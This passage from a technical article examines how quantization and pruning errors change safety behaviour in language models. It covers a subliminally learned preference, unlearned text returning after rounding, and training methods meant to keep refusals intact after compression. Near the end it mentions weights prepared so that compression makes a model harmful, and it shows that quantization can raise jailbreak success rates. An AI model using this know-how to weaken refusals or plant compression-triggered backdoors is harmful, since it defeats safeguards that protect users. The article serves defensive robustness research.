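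Even a single rounding erases a sufficiently small update. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 to make fewer mistakes in long programming tasks. The norm of their update was 0.009% of the norm of the weights (own arithmetic), about a ninth of the relative size of the DPO update. The median change was 1.5% of a bf16 step, and only 2.6% of the changes reached half a step.

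After rounding to bf16, the change in the weights had 34% of the update's length and a cosine of about 0.26 with it, so its projection onto the update was about 9% of the update's length (own arithmetic). Sandha and colleagues also merged the update into Nvidia's own low-precision release, which stores some matrices in 8 bits and others in 4, and kept that release's rounding grid. Across all the matrices they had updated, 7% of the update's length survived, but no stored value changed in the 4-bit matrices.

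The conclusion that rounding is not just unbiased noise is right for weights that start on the grid. The loss also affected behaviour, since an ordinary adapter trained on the same data lost most of its benchmark gains after merging. Another adapter lost the same share of its length but kept its gains, because it was trained with the rounded weights throughout.

This exception would matter for a developer who takes a model released in 4 bits, adds a little safety training and rounds the weights back to the same grid. It does not cover the usual case, in which someone compresses a 16-bit chat model to 4 bits for the first time. That model's weights lie on the bf16 grid, but they can fall almost anywhere within the much wider 4-bit intervals. The unlearning experiments also fall under the usual case, and their updates had already shown their effect at 16 bits.

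### A hidden preference under two quantizers

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured whether an update and the behaviour it produced both survived rounding. They used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from another model's output even though that output never mentions it. A teacher copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to prefer pandas, continued 30,000 number sequences. They kept only the outputs that were clean lists of numbers, sampled 7,500 of these, and trained two students on them with different random seeds. They also trained two controls on number sequences from a teacher without the prompt.

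Each model answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal. The students gave "panda" probabilities of 53% and 56%, and the controls about 17%. The study defines net strength as the gap between a student and the average control under the same compression, divided by the same gap at 16 bits. A value of 1 means the preference has not changed.

The main comparison was between two 4-bit quantizers that use no calibration data. Half-Quadratic Quantization (HQQ) fits a grid to each group of weights, and NormalFloat (NF4) uses 16 values spaced more closely near zero. Both used groups of 64 and left the output layer at 16 bits, and their error norms differed by about 4%. HQQ raised the panda probability to 61% and 67%, while NF4 lowered it to 28% and 30%. The controls stayed near 17%.

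Masud and Shefa then took the HQQ error for the whole model, including the output layer, and reversed its signs or shuffled it within each group. They did the same for students trained on text that openly mentions pandas. The table gives net strength for the two seeds.

| Change to the weights | Subliminal students | Explicitly trained students |
|---|---|---|
| HQQ, output layer at 16 bits | 1.23, 1.30 | 0.99, 1.02 |
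| NF4, output layer at 16 bits | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.04, 0.98 |
| HQQ, whole model | 1.33, 1.40 | 1.16, 1.19 |
| Same error, signs reversed | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.93, 1.11 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.26, 0.22 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| Shuffle 3 | 1.52, 1.58 | 1.02, 0.92 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.98, 0.82 |

Error size cannot explain the differences between the shuffles, and Masud and Shefa conclude that the arrangement of the errors decides the outcome. But neither real arrangement is unusual, because HQQ and NF4 both lie within the range of the four shuffles, about one standard deviation above and below their mean (own arithmetic). As with refusal in Kaya's two chat models, one fixed random error could have moved the behaviour as far as the real one did.

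The comparison with Gaussian noise seems to support this reading less. Three draws with the same norm in every layer lowered the students' panda probability by 1 to 2, 6 to 9 and 20 to 22 points, while HQQ on the whole model raised it by 12 and 16. But three of the four shuffles also lowered it, and the fourth raised it by more than HQQ did. Disturbing the weights seems to weaken this preference more often than it strengthens it, though the size and direction of the effect vary widely.

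Erasure does not explain why NF4 weakened the preference. NF4 removed about 70% of the preference but cancelled only 0.6% of the update along the update's own direction. The projection of the quantized delta on the original was 0.994 with NF4 and 0.998 with HQQ, as the derivation predicts for weights spread over their rounding intervals.

A quantized delta can have a projection above 99% without being a near copy of the original. The rounding errors of the student and base model had a cosine of 0.96 with NF4 and 0.88 with HQQ. If the two errors have equal length, they differ by 28% of that length with NF4 and 49% with HQQ. If all updates have the same size, the derivation gives a cosine of 1 − 6(|d|/s)(1 − |d|/s), so the average update would be 0.7% of a step with NF4 and 2% with HQQ (own arithmetic).

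The two estimates should be nearly equal because the update was the same and the errors were similar in size. The simple model assumes that base and student share a grid, but each quantizer fits its grid to the model it compresses. A small shift in HQQ's fitted grid could add to the difference, though the study does not test this.

A test on the output layer rules out erasure even more directly, because fine-tuning did not change that layer, so rounding it cannot cancel any of the update. Rounding only that layer to 3 bits still lowered the students' panda probability to between 41% and 42%, while the base model stayed near 17%. The preference therefore depends partly on weights that fine-tuning did not change, and rounding errors in those weights can weaken it.

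The activations did not predict the behaviour either. Masud and Shefa measured the consistent shift that fine-tuning causes in the model's internal state at layer 14. The shift kept roughly 90% of its orientation and over 93% of its strength under both HQQ and Gaussian noise at the 4-bit error size, even though HQQ strengthened the preference and noise weakened it.

Across the real quantizers, including 8-bit HQQ, net strength varied much less in the explicitly trained students (0.98 to 1.19) than in the subliminal students (0.27 to 1.40). To match the preference at 16 bits, Masud and Shefa stopped the explicit training after nine steps, while the subliminal training ran for 342 and changed the weights more. If rounding mainly erased small updates, the explicit preference should have suffered more. It held up better, which is evidence against erasure, but the two kinds of training differ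 in too many ways for this comparison to show what makes a preference stable.

The study tested one model with one harmless preference and measured only the first word of each answer. Four shuffles and three noise draws give at best a rough idea of the range that random errors would produce. The second seed adds less evidence than an independent model would, because both students started from the same base model and probably have similar rounding errors. The study did not test refusals, but a refusal learned from thousands of explicit examples may behave more like the explicit preference than the subliminal one.

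### What else could explain the unlearning result

In the 2024 study, quantization moved the unlearned models from all four constrained methods towards the quantized original on the news articles, and three quantizers with different errors gave similar scores. This consistency, which the panda preference did not show, still needs an explanation, because a first-order effect of one random error should strengthen forgetting in some builds and weaken it in others. Almost any disturbance of that size restores the text.

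Forgetting may be fragile. Unlearning could have moved the weights into a small region where the model suppresses the text, and almost any error as large as that of 4-bit rounding would then move them out of it, whatever the error's direction. In the Taylor expansion, the second-order term would work against forgetting. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which forgetting survives if the rounded weights stay within a broad region of low loss. The rise in utility is also consistent with this, if the damage from unlearning is as fragile as the forgetting.

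The update may also be intact but work only in combination with the original weights. Training fitted D to W, but the compressed model applies it to W + E. Since E is far longer than D, the layers may respond to D differently. The panda experiment shows that this can happen to some degree, because NF4 kept the update but lost most of its effect.

Later unlearning studies suggest that whether rounding restores unlearned material depends on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports partial recovery on the news articles, where 4-bit rounding raised the unlearned model's verbatim score by 4.69 points to 5.79 and its knowledge score by 9.43 points to 28.80. The quantized original model scored 46.40 and 54.32. On the books, neither score rose. *KUDA* (2026) found some loss of utility at 4 bits but no consistent recovery of knowledge.

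In *DurableUn* (2026), forgotten content returned when the adapter's own weights were rounded to 4 bits, with a step size based on the largest weight in each row. Because this step scales with the adapter's weights, the usual explanation, that the update is too small for the original model's rounding grid, does not apply. A merged model in NF4 behaved differently.

Two controls would separate these explanations. The first adds Gaussian noise of the same size as the 4-bit error to the unlearned model at 16 bits. The noise leaves the update in place, so the text should stay forgotten if rounding brings it back by erasing the update, but return if the forgetting is fragile. The second quantizes the original model and adds the full unlearning update at 16 bits, giving Q(W) + D. If rounding had merely erased the update, this model should forget the text. If it still reproduces the text, the update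 does not work on rounded weights, and making it cross the rounding boundaries would not be enough to preserve the forgetting.

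## Which perturbation to train against

Hardening means training a model before release so that its safety behaviour survives later changes to its weights. One way to do this is to add an error E to the weights W at each training step, measure the loss at W + E, and update W to lower that loss. The training text needs both harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer, or the model may learn to refuse more. The developer also has to decide which errors to use.

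### Four training targets

In the table, L is the training loss, with gradient g and Hessian H, and s is the rounding step. ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

| Target | Quantity to minimise | Approximate addition to L(W) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | average loss when every weight gets noise of standard deviation σ | ½σ² tr(H) |
| Small ball | worst loss for any error of length up to ρ | ρ‖g‖ |
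| Rounding choices | worst loss when each weight can be off by up to half a step | (s/2)‖g‖₁ |
| Simulated compressors | average loss of copies made by chosen compressors | average of g·E + ½EᵀHE over their errors |

Gaussian training draws fresh noise at every step. The first-order effects average to zero, which leaves a penalty on curvature.

Sharpness-aware minimization is the usual way to train against the worst weight error in a small ball. It moves the weights a distance ρ along the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Each step therefore needs two gradients instead of one.

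The third target comes from *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues, 2020), which penalizes ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. To first order, the worst rounding error moves every weight half a step in the direction that raises the loss, for a total increase of (s/2)‖g‖₁. A small ‖g‖₁ therefore limits the first-order damage from any rounding rule that keeps errors within half a step, at any number of bits. The penalty leaves out curvature because finding the worst second-order error within these limits is NP-hard.

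Training against simulated compressors, also called quantization-aware training, computes the loss with compressed weights. The usual method passes the gradient back as if rounding had left the weights unchanged.

### How far each target reaches

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a norm of about 82, so a 9% rounding error has a norm of about 7. Sharpness-aware minimization typically uses a radius of about 0.05 for the whole network, so the error in this one matrix is about 150 times that radius. In a model with 7 billion such weights, the total rounding error has a norm of about 150, or 3,000 times the radius. The radius is 0.003% of the norm of all the model's weights, less than the 0.01% to 0.1% that DPO typically moves them (own arithmetic).

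A short error in the worst direction can still do as much damage as a long random one. To first order, the worst error in the ball changes the loss by 0.05‖g‖, while a random error as long as the rounding error typically changes it by 0.0018‖g‖. The worst error also does more second-order damage if the direction of greatest curvature holds more than 0.13% of the total curvature (own arithmetic). The ball is therefore a demanding test of the model close to its original weights, but training never measures the loss anywhere near as far away as the compressed model. Any benefit for compression depends on low slope and curvature inside the ball persisting far outside it.

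Enlarging the ball to the length of a rounding error would probably not work. In Chen and colleagues' tests, changes in deliberately chosen directions ruined every score even at the smallest distance they tried. At a radius of 150, the worst model in the ball would always be broken, and its loss would be of little use for improving the original.

Chen and colleagues also prove that robustness to random errors limits the damage from worst-case errors, at least for a smoothed version of the model. In standard bounds, if a score averages 99.9% under Gaussian noise of size σ, that average stays above 50% after any weight change shorter than about 3σ. With their noise of 0.01 per weight, the bound covers changes up to 0.03 long. The rounding error in the 7-billion-weight example is about 5,000 times as long (own arithmetic), so the bound does not cover the worst error of that length.

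The rounding-choices target uses errors of realistic size for every weight, but it assumes every error has the more harmful sign. If the gradient entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the first-order effect of its worst error is over 100,000 times that of a typical random rounding error in a model of this size (own arithmetic). Gaussian noise of 0.0018 per weight is the closest match in scale to ordinary 4-bit rounding, because it moves the weights the right distance without assuming harmful signs.

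### Why zero-mean noise can protect refusals

Training against noise can help even if random errors strengthen refusal as often as they weaken it, because weakening refusal raises the loss more than strengthening it lowers the loss.

A model's margin m for refusing a harmful request is the log-odds of refusing over complying. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is 0.127 at a margin of 2. If one error raises the margin to 4 and the opposite error lowers it to 0, the average margin is still 2, but the average loss is 0.356, because the loss rises more at the lower margin than it falls at the higher one. If each error moved the margin by only 1, the average loss would be 0.181 (own arithmetic). Training under noise therefore favours weights for which individual errors have smaller effects, even though those effects average to zero.

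For small noise, the average loss rises by

½σ² [p(1 − p)‖g_m‖² − (1 − p) tr(H_m)]

where p is the probability of refusing and g_m and H_m are the gradient and Hessian of the margin. The variance of the margin's first-order shift across random draws is σ²‖g_m‖², so the first term penalises sensitivity to single draws. The second term penalises any tendency of the margin to fall on average under noise. A developer who trained only on the average margin would miss the first term, which determines how far one fixed compression error is likely to move a refusal.

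The model can also reduce the loss under noise by refusing more confidently. At a margin of 4, errors that move the margin by 2 in either direction give an average loss of only 0.065. The penalty on sensitivity is much weaker too, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at a margin of 4 (own arithmetic). Noise training therefore acts mostly on requests where a small shift can change the decision.

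Small-ball training also penalises sensitivity, adding ρ(1 − p)‖g_m‖ for a single request. But for a batch, it uses the gradient of the average loss, so opposite effects on different requests cancel. A weight change that weakens refusal on half the requests and strengthens it equally on the others may add almost nothing to the first-order penalty, whereas Gaussian training penalises the effect on each request separately. Smaller batches reduce this difference.

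### What Gaussian noise leaves out

Suppose the compression errors have an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the size of each weight's random error and the correlations between errors. The average loss is then approximately

L + g·μ + ½μᵀHμ + ½tr(HΣ)

Equal Gaussian noise sets μ to zero, gives every weight the same variance and makes all the errors independent. Real compression can violate each of these assumptions.

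Pruning errors always point towards zero, so μ is not zero, and outliers make the variance unequal between groups.

Coherent columns and calibration mainly affect the correlations between errors, and GPTQ correlates its errors by design. In the Qwen3-32B matrix where aligned errors multiplied the predicted damage by 32, Gaussian noise would need a norm almost six times as large to do as much damage (own arithmetic).

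A developer can keep much of this structure by sampling other kinds of errors during training:

- Group-scaled rounding noise is uniform noise one step wide, with the step calculated separately for each group. It gives larger errors to groups with outliers, as real rounding does.
- A magnitude mask deletes the smallest weights, with the share varying from step to step. It covers deletion and shrinkage.
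- A shuffled real error is a compressor's own error, rearranged within each group as in Kaya's controls.

In earlier experiments on refusal and on a trained preference for pandas, different shuffles of the same error had very different effects. Training should therefore use a new shuffle at each step, or the model may adapt to only one of them. The mixture of pruning and rounding errors also needs balancing, because pruning could dominate the training if both appeared equally often. Deleting half the weights produces an error about three times as long as 4-bit rounding does, and so about nine times as large in squared length.

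None of these samples reproduces the alignment in Qwen3-32B or the correlations that GPTQ creates. To cover those, the developer would have to compress the model with real compressors, using several calibration samples for GPTQ. The developer does not have to compress the model again at every step, because small updates leave most rounded values unchanged.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found some evidence in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that refusals tolerate random weight changes. They moved the weights of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions, scaling the change in each layer to the norm of its weights. At each distance, they sent each model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted replies without a refusal phrase as successful attacks. Refusals persisted near the original weights but collapsed abruptly farther away. They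 called the stable region the "safety basin".

Their measure of the basin, VISAGE, averages the model's safety along three random directions, over weight changes of up to 50% of the norm either way. A 4-bit rounding error is about 9% of the norm, so more than four-fifths of that range lies beyond it (own arithmetic). A model could improve its score by staying safe under much larger changes without becoming safer at 4 bits.

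The requests were also easy to refuse. The four unmodified models had attack success rates of only 0.19% to 2.5% on the full set of 520. Their margins on such requests are probably large, so the flat basin does not conflict with the shifts of 6 to 10 points that Kaya found on harder prompts.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) still uses this measure, reporting a VISAGE score of 56.1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning with its method, well above the scores of the other methods it tested. This is evidence of robustness in random directions, but VISAGE does not measure refusal in a compressed model.

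### Results from image classifiers

Alizadeh and colleagues compared three of the four targets, all except Gaussian noise, on image classifiers. They used a direct penalty on ‖g‖ to represent the small-ball target. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet after rounding both weights and activations.

| Training | Unrounded | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.70% | 69.20% | 63.80% | 0.30% |
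| Penalty on ‖g‖ | 68.34% | 68.02% | 64.52% | 0.19% |
| Penalty on ‖g‖₁ | 70.07% | 69.92% | 66.39% | 0.22% |
| Stronger penalty on ‖g‖₁ | 64.02% | 63.76% | 61.19% | 55.32% |
| Simulated 8-bit rounding | – | 70.06% | 60.18% | 0.13% |
| Simulated 6-bit rounding | – | – | 69.63% | 11.34% |
| Simulated 4-bit rounding | – | – | – | 57.50% |

Simulated rounding gave the best result at the precision used in training, but it transferred poorly to lower precision. A model trained for 8 bits did worse at 6 bits than one with no special training. The stronger penalty on ‖g‖₁ preserved most of the accuracy at every precision, but it lowered accuracy by almost six points before any rounding.

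In a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, ordinary training gave 11.47% accuracy at 4 bits. The penalty on ‖g‖ raised this to 63.93%, the penalty on ‖g‖₁ to 85.99%, and simulated 4-bit rounding to 89.79%. Training with simulated rounding at one bit width can still work well at another. For ResNet-18 on the same images, simulated 6-bit rounding gave 88.17% at 4 bits, slightly better than the 87.62% from the penalty on ‖g‖₁.

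Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the advantage of ‖g‖₁ to the number of weights, N. Since ‖g‖₁ can be √N times as large as ‖g‖, a small ‖g‖ does not guarantee a small worst-case rounding effect in a large network. This argument applies to errors with the worst possible signs. If real compression errors have nearly random signs, their typical first-order effect depends on ‖g‖, so the advantage may be smaller in language models. Penalizing ‖g‖₁ also made each pass through the training data take 5.6 to 8.7 times as long (own calculation from the paper's timings), although the penalty was needed only in the last 15 passes.

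Xia, Pang and Deng (2025), in *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated*, trained with Gaussian noise fitted to real rounding errors. At the start of each pass, they rounded the current model and measured the mean and variance of the error in each output channel. They then added noise with those statistics to the weights, and similar noise to the activations. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy at 4 bits was

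- 76.47% with ordinary training;
- 77.22% when they averaged the weights from the last part of training, another way to find a flat region;
- 77.86% with the fitted noise;
- 78.50% with both.

Weight noise contributed more than activation noise. Removing the weight noise but keeping the weight averaging reduced accuracy from 78.50% to 77.27%, almost the same as with averaging alone.

To keep training stable, the method uses the difference between two noise samples as each perturbation. This doubles the variance if the samples are independent, and it cancels the measured mean, so the training noise does not include systematic shrinkage. The results also call for caution because the paper is an unfinished draft, with placeholder text and a table in which some 2-bit models score more than 10 points higher than the full-precision model.

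Depth could limit what noise training achieves. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) measures how much noise in the weights and activations a network tolerates before its accuracy falls halfway to chance. Training with noise roughly doubled this tolerance in shallow networks, but the gain shrank with depth. It disappeared by 24 layers in plain fully connected networks. In a small vision transformer, whose design is closer to that of a language model, the gain fell from a factor of 2.0 at 2 layers to 1.67 at 16.

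The gain shrank because the deeper hardened networks broke down sooner under strong noise. Under weak noise, training made the output of the plain networks 1.6 to 1.8 times less sensitive at every depth tested. An error of 9% may be weak enough for many language models to keep this benefit. Next-word accuracy in the GPT-2 models halved only at noise of 15% to 30%, although the two smallest Pythia models reached that point at 5% and 8%. Tarawneh tested these language models but trained none of them under noise, so the size of the gain in a large chat model is unknown.

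Near the point where accuracy collapsed, real quantization error was up to about twice as harmful as Gaussian noise of the same size in the convolutional networks and vision transformers, and about equally harmful in the fully connected networks. A developer might therefore train with noise somewhat larger than the expected rounding error. Varying the classifiers' median decision margin by up to a factor of five changed their noise tolerance by at most 16%. A larger refusal margin may offer less protection than the logistic example suggests if it is also more sensitive to changes in the weights.

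### Noise training on chat models

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested noise training directly on refusals in *Aligned but Fragile*. Their zeroth-order method draws a random Gaussian direction v and measures the loss at W + βv and W − βv. It then moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss, by an amount proportional to the difference in loss. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the loss under Gaussian noise of size β. They tried values of β from 0.0001 to 0.003, a range that includes the 4-bit rounding error of 0.0018 in the example above.

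They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 100 ordinary gradient steps on 800 safety examples and then for 10 zeroth-order steps. In some runs, they updated only a few layers during the zeroth-order steps, chosen either by SNIP or Wanda, two pruning scores, or by how much the safety loss rose when they added noise to a layer or quantized it. The table gives the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests on which a classifier judged the attack successful. The last column is for strong Gaussian weight noise.

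| Version of the model | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 16.7 |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Then noise training, all layers | 6.7 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Then noise training, sensitive layers | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Then noise training, layers chosen by SNIP | 7.0 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Then noise training, layers chosen by Wanda | 7.0 | 13.7 | 10.7 |

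Most of the improvement at 4 bits came from ordinary safety training, with no special protection against weight errors. This fits the logistic model, where a larger margin also protects refusals. The training worsened perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.3 to 9.4. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy on ordinary tasks but not refusals of harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from refusing more often in general.

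Training all layers with noise lowered the 4-bit rate further, from 9.0% to 6.7%. Two other scores for the same replies also improved, from 8.3% to 5.7% and from 13.7% to 8.3%. Average attack success was also lower with this method than with 10 more ordinary steps.

This gain probably does not come from robustness to noise. The all-layer training was designed to reduce the effect of strong weight noise, but the results under such noise stayed at 12.0%. It also barely changed the 16-bit model's perplexity, which went from 9.4069 to 9.4067.

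The versions with selected layers strengthen this doubt. They behaved almost identically at 16 bits and under weight noise, but their 4-bit attack rates ranged from 9.0% to 13.7%, and two were higher than without noise training. This spread could come partly from rounding, because even a small weight update changes which way some weights round and so gives each version a slightly different compression error. The percentages are consistent with 300 requests, in which case the improvement from 9.0% to 6.7% is a difference of seven requests. Testing each version with several rounding errors, for example from different group sizes, would help show whether noise training hardened the model or the rounding happened to be favorable.

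The second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, gives little further support. After ordinary safety training, noise training lowered the 4-bit attack rate from 8.7% to 7.7%. Under the weakest weight noise, the rate stayed at 12.2%.

Liu and colleagues' measurements of the original models also show that perplexity is a poor guide to how much noise to use in training. In Llama, 4-bit weights raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and attack success from 10.7% to 21.0%. Gaussian noise raised perplexity more, to 13.9, but raised attack success only to 15.7%. Noise matched to the 4-bit model's perplexity would therefore probably have weakened refusal in Llama less than quantization did. In Qwen, 4-bit weights lowered attack success from 29.7% to 27.7%, while noise that raised perplexity from 7.6 to 10.0 raised attack success to 31.4%.

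Chen and colleagues report that training a language model for robustness to Gaussian noise also reduced catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning on a new task damages earlier abilities. This supports the idea that noise training can widen the region where a model works well, but the result concerns weight changes from fine-tuning rather than compression errors.

None of these studies trains the same chat model against both random and worst-case errors and then compares refusals after compression. Such a test would train several copies of one model with the same safety data and computing time, each against a different type of error. Another copy would get only ordinary safety training. The developer would then compress every copy with several methods not used in training and measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. How much the change in refusals varies across the compressed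 copies matters as much as the average change, because noise training is meant to reduce the effect of each error.

### Choosing a target or testing the build

Noise is a sensible default for a developer who does not know how others will compress the model. It moves the weights a realistic distance, takes little more compute than ordinary training and penalises sensitivity to single errors. Group-scaled rounding noise is probably better than equal Gaussian noise, because it follows the real error sizes with little extra compute. Magnitude masks are worth adding if users are likely to prune the model. Support for noise comes mostly from the mathematics and from small image classifiers, since its measured benefit for refusals in compressed chat models is small and uncertain.

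Small-ball training is better suited to defending against deliberate attacks on the weights. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples moves a model in directions that are nearly the worst case for its safety, while fine-tuning on data like the original training data behaves more like a random change. Compression is also usually much closer to a random change than to the worst case, so training against the worst direction guards against errors that ordinary compressors are unlikely to make. It may still help if it flattens the loss well beyond the ball.

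The penalty on ‖g‖₁ is attractive when one set of weights has to work at many precisions, because it does not depend on a particular grid. However, it makes training take more compute and may lower accuracy before compression. The evidence for it comes from networks far smaller than chat models and does not cover refusals.

A developer that publishes its own compressed copies can most directly prepare for them by simulating the same compressors in training. The image results favour this approach at the precision used in training. In the Nemotron experiment described earlier, the adapter that kept its gains after rounding had also been trained with rounded weights. But a model fitted to one rounding grid may do worse on another, so a developer who doesn't know which compressors will be used should train with a mix of them.

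Testing each build is the main alternative to hardening. Even a well-hardened model has one fixed error after compression, and only testing that copy can show how its refusals have changed. If compression changes the label on 15% of prompts, a paired test with 400 prompts measures the shift with a standard error of about 1.9 points. About 1,300 prompts would be needed to detect a shift of 3 points with 80% probability (own arithmetic). These tests take little compute compared with training a model, and they cover every kind of error in the tested copy, including coherent columns and calibration effects.

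Peng and colleagues found that a slight random change to the weights makes existing jailbreak prompts much less effective. Testing a compressed copy with only those prompts can therefore make it look safer than it is, so a tester should also search for new attacks against that copy.

A developer can test the copies it publishes but not every copy that others make later. Hardening could lower the risk in those untested copies, so testing and hardening work best together. A malicious supplier can prepare weights so that ordinary compression makes the model harmful, and neither noise training nor the results on random noise in honestly trained models address that threat.
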